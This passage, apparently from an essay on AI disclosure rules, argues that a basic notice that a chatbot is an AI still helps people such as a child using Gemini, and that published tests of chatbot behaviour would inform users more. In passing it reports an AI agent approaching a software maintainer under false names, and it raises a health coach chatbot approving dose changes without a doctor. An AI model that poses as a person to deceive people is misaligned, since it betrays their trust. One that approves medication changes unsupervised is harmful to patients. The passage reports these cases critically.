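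The basic notice is still useful to some people. A child who reaches Gemini through a search page, as Emma did, might not realise that a chatbot is writing the answers. The software maintainer whom an AI agent approached under false names had no way of knowing that it was an AI. The notice is very easy to provide, so the case for dropping it is weak even if it helps only a few people.

Judging by the warnings in the DISARM experiment, telling people how a chatbot behaves seems to help more than telling them that it is a program. The woman with the blood pressure tablets already knows that about her coach. She would learn much more from a published test of how often it approves a change of dose without a doctor, but no law described here requires the company to publish one.
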